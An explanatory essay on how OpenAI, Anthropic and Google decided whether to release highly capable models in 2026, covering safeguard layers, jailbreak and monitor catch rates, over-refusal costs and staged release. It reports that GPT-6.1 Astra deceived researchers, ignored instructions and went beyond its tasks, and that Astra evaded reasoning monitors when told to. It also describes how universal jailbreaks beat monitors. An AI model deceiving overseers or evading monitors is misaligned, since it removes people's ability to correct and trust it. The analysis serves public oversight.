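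OpenAI released Astra two days later. It judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, partly because Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have had to get past the monitors. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to expand this access through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. The company's argument about the benefits was similar to the one for GPT-5.6, but it gave far fewer people the abilities that mattered most, because Astra could carry out the attacks as well as find the flaws.

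Some of the evidence favored waiting. OpenAI relied partly on monitors that read the model's written reasoning, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI put more weight on tests in which Astra respected its limits. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. That judgement is defensible, but someone more worried about a model hiding its intentions could have seen the same results and waited.

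It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Under the 2025 framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI could reply that the rating wasn't final until September, and that its new security requirements were the safeguards the rule demanded. But it worked out those requirements while it was already developing the model, and a threshold is meant to ensure that they are settled beforehand.

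OpenAI kept changing its controls after the release. In November it published measures for research, internal use and public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. In August, the company had given its teams 30 minutes to decide whether the most serious alerts were false alarms before they had to pause the work. The 35-second figure doesn't include the time staff take to decide whether to stop the model, so it can't be compared directly with the 30 minutes.

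### Why OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed in late September that it wouldn't because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

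These failures were in how the model behaved, while the delays to GPT-6 Astra had a lot to do with its capabilities. Vetting customers would have been a poor way to address the failures, because an honest customer could still have ended up with an agent that lied about its work. The model was also supposed to be much better at working without human help, so people would have had fewer chances to notice the lies.

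The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release. It is weaker evidence that the company would withhold a model that customers liked but that others could use to cause harm. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them, so safety and commercial interest mostly aligned in this case. They are more likely to conflict when a model helps criminals, because the victims are usually people who never bought it. GPT-6 Astra was a better test of that conflict. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and restricted a valuable feature, but released it within four weeks of first warning that it might be Critical.

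### Should companies judge their own products?

Thresholds are less objective than they look. OpenAI's Critical rating depends on what counts as a "hardened" target, and results from Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute suggest that testers use "hardened" to describe quite different defences. A company that wanted a lower rating could choose a stricter definition.

The standard for safeguards is even less exact. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but doesn't say what probability would be low enough. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a framework with no stated level of assurance "isn't much of a commitment". Stating a number would at least force the company to show how it reached its estimate, and outsiders could then argue with the assumptions. It wouldn't solve the problem on its own, because nobody can reliably tell a one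 in a thousand chance of a catastrophe from one in ten thousand.

Companies can also rewrite the rules. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework in under two years. Frequent changes are sensible in a fast-moving field, and some made the rules stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review. However, a commitment means little if the company can revise it just before it becomes hard to keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's February rewrite, replies that the policy had always allowed for such changes, and had warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers didn't make similar ones.

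Commercial pressure makes all these judgements harder to trust. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models, and it was preparing another for October. At that pace, a month is a long time to delay a release. How well the company staffed its safety work is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

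The companies have some good replies. Their staff know the models best and can test them months before anyone else. They publish their reasoning, sometimes including results that make them look bad, such as Astra's ability to evade monitors. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have ways for employees to report violations, and Anthropic shows its full risk reports to at least 200 of its staff, which makes it harder to hide a damaging finding. Some governments have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal duties. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements.

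Outside evaluators now check part of this work. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6, and the research organisation Apollo Research examined whether the model deliberately underperformed in tests. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test Astra. Outside testing can catch mistakes and makes it harder for a company to exaggerate. But under its framework, OpenAI seeks outside testing when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Its own leaders decide what to do with the results. The AI Security Institute published its support for Astra's Critical rating on 1 December, three months after the release.

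Anthropic's rules for outside review are more detailed. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, they see a nearly complete version of the risk report, and they publish their disagreements. Anthropic must hold a review only if its trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that the public couldn't judge it. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for their comments before it acts.

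US senator Chris Van Hollen had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra and was still waiting for answers to his questions when the company withdrew GPT-6.1. He welcomed the withdrawal but complained that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing" (post reproduced in lamplighter, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*). Outside testing gives the public better grounds for that trust, but evaluators can't stop a release if they can only publish a warning.

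## What stands between an ordinary user and dangerous help?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra to the public because it judged that their safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. For someone with an ordinary account, some of these safeguards apply before the user types anything, some work while the model is writing, and some depend on patterns that appear only over many conversations. None is very reliable alone, so the protection they provide together depends largely on whether a single trick can beat them all.

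### The checks in order

The first barrier is the usage policy. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI permits cybersecurity teaching, debugging, and security work led by a person, such as looking for flaws in code. It forbids making and spreading advanced malware. It also bars ordinary users from some work with legitimate uses, such as long, automated searches for flaws. The shopkeeper from earlier may ask about their own login page, but may not send an agent to break into other shops' login pages.

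A written rule doesn't stop anyone who is willing to break it, as the Grok images showed, but it defines what later checks should look for and gives the company grounds to close an account. Developers can also refuse to serve certain countries or organisations. Alongside its programme for vetted security workers, OpenAI says it is taking extra steps to restrict access by "high-risk entities" and in "high-risk jurisdictions". People can often hide their location by routing their traffic through another country, so a regional block works best against those who make little effort to get around it.

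The next check is the model's refusal. OpenAI trains its models on examples of dangerous requests, some from real use and some invented, until they decline similar ones. In a test of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time with no other safeguard running. Refusals need no extra software, but an unusual request may not resemble any of the training examples. OpenAI trained the biology refusals separately from the monitors, so a request that gets past one won't necessarily get past the other. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model has less to reveal.

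The fast topic classifier then checks every conversation, so the slower monitor only has to review the small part of traffic about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If the classifier fails to flag a dangerous conversation, the monitor may never review it. The classifier doesn't cover fraud or sexual images, so OpenAI has to rely on other measures for those.

On the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, the classifiers that can pause a reply partway through look for warning patterns in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. In principle, this should help detect disguised requests. Odd wording might fool a program that reads only the text, but the model has to interpret the request before it can answer, and its activations may reflect the request's meaning. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for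 each one.

The slower monitor checks the reply against a list of threats and is deliberately stricter than the model's own refusals. For example, unless the user belongs to a programme for vetted researchers, it can block help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, even though a legitimate laboratory might well need that help.

Finally, OpenAI can act against an account. An account that reaches a set level of risk may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. Repetition matters because one question about combining software flaws could be curiosity, but dozens of attempts look more like a project. Short of a suspension or ban, OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or withdraw advanced features. A company that builds its own product on OpenAI's models can label each request with a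 code for the person who made it, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the company's other users.

### Ten lucky attempts, or one good trick

OpenAI tested the topic classifiers and the slower monitor together on difficult examples that specialists had checked. The combined system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases, so about one biology case in nineteen and one cybersecurity case in five got through.

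The danger from missed requests depends on how many successes an attacker needs. Suppose that the monitors miss each forbidden cybersecurity request 19.4% of the time, and that the misses are independent. If an attack needs ten such requests in a row to get through, the chance that all ten do is 0.194^10, about one in 13 million. But if one useful reply is enough and the attacker can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.806^10, about 88%. With the miss rate for biology requests, that chance is about 41%.

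The monitors alone are therefore weak protection when a single answer is enough to cause harm. Account enforcement matters more in those cases because it can limit how many times a user can try. OpenAI also applies its argument about long chains of steps to biology. It expects an attacker to need repeated troubleshooting for their particular problems, which frequent refusals or bans would disrupt. This argument seems more convincing for novices than for experts, who may be missing only one piece of a plan.

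The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Checking only the user's prompt caught 74.9% of the cybersecurity cases, and checking only the model's output caught 79.8%. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, about 5% of cases (0.251 × 0.202) would escape both. The overall miss rate was 19.4%, nearly four times as high. If a case counted as caught when either check flagged it, the two must often miss the same cases. This is unsurprising, since a request that looks innocent will often get a reply that looks innocent too.

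A universal jailbreak removes this independence. If a trick that works once works every time, ten successes in a row are as likely as one. In the example above, the attacker's chance rises from one in 13 million to about one in five.

OpenAI therefore concentrated its testing on universal jailbreaks. It searched for them automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) of computing on one specialised A100 chip. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with the model working through hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI made fixes, it succeeded on none.

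The fall from 10% to 0% is good evidence that OpenAI can fix a weakness it knows about, but much weaker evidence about other weaknesses, because OpenAI measured it on the same attack that had guided the fixes. Four private testing organisations also attacked the safeguards over more than a month, and before the launch OpenAI dealt with everything they found. The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every round of its cybersecurity testing, often within hours, and expected to find more.

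Unlike a criminal, the outside testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled their attempts. An ordinary user would probably need longer to find a working method, but these tests can't show how much longer. The delay no longer helps once somebody publishes such a method, so OpenAI also keeps a team available around the clock to investigate and block new ones.

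### Why a test score is not a catch rate in real use

The 80.6% figure comes from a test set that combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted to catch, and invented examples of behaviour that hadn't appeared in real use. It therefore doesn't measure the share of people OpenAI catches trying to misuse its models for hacking. Many real offenders are probably clumsier than those in the test, which would make the true rate higher. But real attackers can also see what gets blocked and try something else, which a fixed test doesn't capture. And misuse that OpenAI has never noticed is in the test only if somebody thought to invent an example of it.

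A model's safety score can depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe responses to 94.3% of the requests in OpenAI's usual test of severe biology refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the same model refused only 10.3% of severe biology requests in a test made up of jailbreaks written by other AI models. Neither test included the model's monitors. The second score was bound to be low because the jailbreaks were designed to beat earlier models, but it shows that the first score does little to predict how the model would respond to a skilled attacker.

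GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the same severe biology jailbreaks. OpenAI had trained it against an attacker model that wrote some of the prompts, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, which makes the result more convincing. A new jailbreak method could still succeed more often than either attacker did.

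For common kinds of misuse, OpenAI can estimate the real rate more closely. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it sampled past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last reply in each with one from the new model, and used software to label the results. It estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI checked the method on an older model, the estimates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates, with larger errors for rarer categories.

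This method works much less well for rare and serious crimes. If one user in a million is planning an attack, even a large sample may not include one. OpenAI also used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and a careful criminal would presumably opt out. A user in an old conversation also can't change tactics in response to the new model's reply.

A catch rate also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a million conversations concern cybersecurity and 100 of them are harmful. Monitors that catch 80.6% of the harmful ones will find about 81. If they also wrongly flag 1% of the harmless conversations, a rate invented for this example, they will raise almost 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred flags will be correct. OpenAI published the monitors' catch rates without a matching false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't do this calculation with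 real figures.

### What changed by GPT-6.2

GPT-6 Astra kept the same basic arrangement of classifiers and monitor. The main changes were in the model's refusals and in how OpenAI treats suspicious accounts. If OpenAI considers an account high-risk, it can switch the model to a stricter setting that refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it normally allows. OpenAI says the monitors can also use more context for these users, including from other conversations. This makes it harder to hide a project by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces.

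OpenAI also added a monitor for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by deleting files or sending private data without permission. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause or end the conversation. It protects honest users from accidents more than it stops criminals. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss bad behaviour or intervene only after the agent has done damage.

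GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November 2026, both with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. During testing, OpenAI found that they resisted jailbreaks less well in some respects than their predecessor, so it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' system card, describes this change as a partial remedy. A newer model therefore isn't automatically harder to misuse, even when the same company has just spent months strengthening the previous one.

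The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside tester, found that with the biology classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. In some cases, the new model replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although the same advice might have worked for the dangerous one.

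With the full safeguards on, the system blocked every request, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the problem. SecureBio reported it to OpenAI 18 days before the release, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The fix mattered because the model's own refusals would be the main protection left if a jailbreak got past the classifiers or OpenAI turned them off for a vetted customer. One safeguard can hide another's failure, so evaluators need to test them separately as well as together.

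### How Anthropic and Google differ

In the frameworks compared earlier, Anthropic commits to monitors for biological and chemical weapons but leaves hacking to its usage policy, while Google DeepMind chooses its safeguards case by case. This lets Google DeepMind's engineers use whatever works best for a particular model, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a safeguard is missing if the company never committed to having it. Anthropic's commitments are easier to check, but only for the subjects they cover.

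These policies aren't directly comparable with the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes the safeguards on a particular product. Comparing the companies' own test results wouldn't show which safeguards are best either, because each company can choose its own examples and decide what counts as harmful. An outside group can make a fairer comparison by sending the same requests to models from several companies. SecureBio's refusal tests, for instance, include Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's models.

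### The cost to people who mean no harm

Biologists have good reason to complain about wrongful refusals. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of harmless requests involving advanced biology. The rate fell to about 8% with GPT-5.5 and about 1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol also gave slightly more unsafe responses than GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra was then much safer on severe requests, while refusing about 2% of the harmless ones. Better training can therefore reduce both wrongful refusals and unsafe responses, at least for a while.

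Those figures cover only the model's own refusals. SecureBio also compared Sol and Astra with their safeguards on, using a set of harmful and harmless biology requests. It counted a reply as a refusal if the system blocked it or if it didn't really answer the question. OpenAI reports these results:

| Biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
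| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 4.7% |

If one in a thousand biology requests is harmful, then out of a million requests, Astra would stop 167 more harmful ones than Sol. It would also wrongly refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 for each extra harmful request stopped. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the harmful request could have contributed to an epidemic, but not if it was a vague question that any textbook answers. The real ratio is probably lower, because the harmless requests in a test like this are likely to be closer to the borderline than ordinary homework is.

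A high safety score can also reflect excessive caution, since a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that contained only harmful ones. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, may resist jailbreaks partly because it tends to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

In cybersecurity, ordinary users lose more. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw can be used in an attack. Both attackers and software developers want these programs. The volunteers who maintain curl spent hours ruling out reports of flaws that didn't exist, and a working demonstration would have settled many of those cases quickly. Vetted defenders can get this help from Astra, but a well-meaning ordinary user who finds a flaw usually can't.

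OpenAI said before Astra's release that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in November that GPT-6.2's tighter limits could restrict some legitimate security research.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also affect people outside cybersecurity, by slowing or stopping work that doesn't seem related to it, including long-running agent tasks. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and continue, but in software that uses the API, the task stops.

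GPT-5.6 users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This is a sensible compromise for routine work, since the weaker model can probably explain an error message just as well. Attackers can retry too, but they get weaker help. The option is much less useful to someone who needs the strongest model, such as a defender looking for a flaw that weaker models have already missed.

The checks also reduce users' privacy. Software scans all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and a person may read some conversations from accounts that reach a risk threshold. People discuss their health, employers and unfinished research with these models, so some may censor themselves even if nobody reads their conversations.

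More privacy makes some safeguards weaker. OpenAI promises certain customers that it won't retain their data, so it can't always explain in detail when the new agent monitor stops a conversation. Some API requests also carry no lasting label that connects them. OpenAI says the monitor still checks these requests, but can't link them into a complete record of what the agent did or pause the conversation automatically. Any safeguard that looks for patterns over time has the same problem, because it needs some record of earlier activity.

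Bans are the harshest penalty, and they are hard to apply fairly in dual-use fields. A professional testing a client's network may repeatedly try to combine flaws, a pattern that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that it may flag valuable defensive work. A wrongly banned researcher could lose a tool they need for their job, while a banned criminal may already have another account. Milder steps, such as blocking only advanced cybersecurity help, do less damage to users flagged by mistake but leave real attackers with an account.

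## How does staged release work, and what does holding a model back cost?

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute expect people to keep finding ways around models' safeguards. A developer can limit the damage by releasing a new model to a small group before everyone else. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, and Google held back Gemini 4 Carbon, a far more capable model, for thirteen days in 2026.

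### What a stage is for

A small first group lets the developer find faults before they affect many people. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. If a thousand early users have fifty conversations each, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them encounters it. If the developer instead releases the model to everyone at once and the public has ten million conversations before anyone traces the fault, it will appear about a hundred times.

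Staged release exposes only the faults that early users are likely to trigger. A vetted security team may well notice an agent deleting the wrong files, but it has no reason to spend weeks trying to get help with a crime. A stage limited to trusted users therefore reveals little about jailbreaks unless the developer also hires people to look for them.

A stage also gives the developer time to strengthen its safeguards and other people time to repair their systems. More testing by the developer can't replace those repairs. If a model can break into hospital software, the software remains vulnerable until somebody fixes it and the hospitals install the fix.

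When a stage should end depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to find faults, the developer can widen access once new users stop reporting serious ones. If the purpose is to improve the safeguards, the safeguards should first pass tests that the developer set in advance. If the purpose is to allow repairs, the stage should last until the most important repairs are made, or until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. After that, waiting mostly hurts defenders. A developer that sets no condition for ending a stage can end it early because a rival has launched something, or prolong it because exclusive access is profitable.

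Staged release may add little when a company's other precautions work well. A narrow release will uncover few new problems if testers have already found the model's most dangerous abilities and allowed for some they missed, safeguards resist attack, and monitors catch misuse. Most new models are also only slightly better than those already on sale. On this view, staging matters most when a company tests badly, has weak safeguards or makes an unusually large advance.

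That seems right about faults and safeguards, but few companies are in that good a position, as the repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 showed. Repairs are also still needed, because one company's excellent safeguards won't stop another from releasing a similar model with poor ones.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model continued whatever text a user gave it, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, but OpenAI first published a version with 124 million. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

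The delay produced some useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version with 774 million weights scored 6.72, so releasing the full model would give forgers little that they didn't already have. OpenAI also reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

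That could mean that the delay worked or that the danger was never very great. Many researchers suspected the danger had been overstated and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. They also objected that they couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have. Shevlane's doctoral study, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, attributes this friction to the expectation that AI researchers publish their code and models promptly so that others can test and build on them. People who wanted to restrict sharing met with resistance.

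Shevlane also sees staged release as dependent on coordination, since one developer's caution achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates released their own replication of the full GPT-2, trained with free computing credits. OpenAI kept withholding its version for about ten more weeks, which mainly affected people who wanted OpenAI's own version.

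In June 2020, OpenAI let approved applicants use GPT-3 through an API but kept the model's weights private. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, citing progress with its safeguards.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it didn't plan to offer the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws.

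Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It made wider access conditional on better safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous model.

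The first flaws fixed included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Maintainers also patched several flaws in Linux that together gave an ordinary user full control of a machine.

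Repairs soon fell behind discoveries. By Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, which turned up 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of them rated serious by the model. Security experts had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

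Some of those 530 reports were only weeks old, which partly explains why there were only 75 patches. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Organisations fixing their own code did much better. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and that business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale.

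In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Gemini 4 Carbon

In the expansion announcement of 2 June, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had yet built safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone. On 9 June it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release" and launched two versions of one new model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, to vetted partners.

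With Fable 5, Anthropic moved from staging the release of the whole model to staging access to its most dangerous abilities. When classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity or most kinds of biology and chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is told. Anthropic estimated that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI later divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way.

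The evidence for the new safeguards was fairly good. Outsiders competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Still, it is hard to tell from outside what changed that week. The last test results may have come in, or Anthropic may have settled for less than it had wanted. It had named a condition for ending the stage but had not said how anyone would know that the safeguards met it.

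The arrangement has lasted, except for almost three weeks in June, when a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

Google's period of restricted access was much shorter. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave it first to selected cyber defenders, planning to add others through its Fairwind programme. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a German report, describes Fairwind as a scheme for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, with over 650 partners. Everyone else would get the model "as soon as possible". Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that Google opened it on 10 November to paying developers, businesses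 and subscribers to a plan that costs at least $100 a month in the US.

Thirteen days is enough to notice some faults and adjust some safeguards, but not to repair much software. Anthropic found that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had discovered, so a typical flaw that Carbon discovered on the first day of the stage would still have been unpatched at the end.

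| Model | Who had it first | Time until wider release | Who got what next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The public, but only in smaller versions | 9 months | Anyone could download the full model |
| GPT-3 | Approved applicants | 17 months | Developers could sign up without waiting |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | 9 weeks | The public got a successor with safeguards, and vetted partners got one with fewer |
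| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cyber defenders | 13 days | Paying developers, businesses and some subscribers |

The stages for the two 2026 models were much shorter than those for GPT-2 and GPT-3, even though the newer models could do far more damage. Better safeguards are part of the reason, since OpenAI had no way to monitor people who downloaded GPT-2. Competition is probably another part, because a nine-month wait in 2026 would have left a company selling a model that several rivals had overtaken.

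### Can repairs reach users in time?

Holding a model back to allow time for repairs relies on defenders temporarily having a tool for finding flaws that attackers don't have. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. That would end the defenders' advantage between December 2026 and June 2027.

After finding a flaw during that time, people still have to confirm that it is real, report it and write a patch, and then everyone who uses the software has to install the patch. Suppose that confirming and reporting a flaw takes a month (an invented figure), writing the patch takes two weeks (Anthropic's average) and installing it takes three months. The last figure matches a finding by the credit-rating agency Moody's, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October, that flaws attackers are already exploiting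 typically take three months to patch. The whole process then takes four and a half months.

If the advantage lasts six months and defenders find flaws at a steady rate, only the flaws found in the first month and a half, a quarter of the total, will be repaired everywhere in time. To raise that share to three quarters, defenders could cut the repair time from four and a half months to one and a half, or the developer could make the advantage last 18 months. Faster repairs look much more achievable, because a developer can't decide when its rivals will catch up.

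Publishing a patch also creates a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch yet. Anthropic found that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Testing every update for a month before installing it used to be sensible caution, but it leaves an organisation exposed for nearly the whole month if an attacker has such a model.

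The public record of repairs is discouraging. According to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings by 2 November, but had listed only 7,349 of them in its public ledger and marked 217 as fixed. It had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes since early September.

However, the project almost certainly repaired more than the 217 flaws counted in the ledger. When Anthropic opened the ledger in May, Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, the same number it had given for its open-source scans, so the ledger appears to leave out the partners' work on their own code. Mozilla alone made 271 fixes. Anthropic later said that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber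 Teams* (2026). That figure counts discoveries, though, and the defenders' advantage depends on how many of those flaws the partners repaired.

The problem looks real for open-source software. By October, Anthropic had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and it began letting maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves, which moved much of the checking to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg of curl, who had ended his project's rewards for reporting flaws because of mistaken AI reports, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Stenberg had gone through 34 of them by early November. Nineteen of those described no vulnerability, and six were minor. Curl may be unusual, because so many people had already searched it for flaws.

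If checking and patching are the slowest steps in repairing software, giving the model to more people who only look for flaws will add to the backlog of unfixed flaws. Giving it to people who can fix their own code should help, as it did at Mozilla. This is a reason to choose early users by what they can repair, and it weakens the case for keeping the model from small software teams, who could also fix what they found.

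Few of the flaws have led to known attacks. VulnCheck matched 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting one of these, which Mythos had found in the file-sharing program Rejetto HFS. Finding it first evidently hadn't protected everyone who ran the program. The low total may mean that careful disclosure worked, or that most of the flaws were of little use to criminals. It is also too early to judge staged release, since the test will come when attackers have comparable models.

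The number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger also rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own scans, but others may be flaws that other people found and fixed while Anthropic's reports sat waiting, as VulnCheck had warned would happen. Where that happened, the software is safer, but it also means that people without Mythos, possibly including criminals, could find the same flaws.

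Beyond a head start, Anthropic wants "a permanent advantage for defenders", in which developers use models to catch flaws before they release the software. Some defensive work lasts. For example, Google DeepMind used agents built on Carbon to prove security guarantees for the code behind the messaging app Signal (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). A proof rules out every attack of a certain kind, so a better model can't find one later unless the proof's assumptions were wrong. But most software has no such proof, and programmers write more of it every day.

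### What holding a model back costs

While a company holds a model back, its own staff usually keep using it. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and obtained promising candidates for nine of 14 target proteins. At the same time, Fable 5 was routing most of the public's biology questions to an older model. Biologists elsewhere may have had equally good projects, and patients will wait longer for any treatments that depended on those projects.

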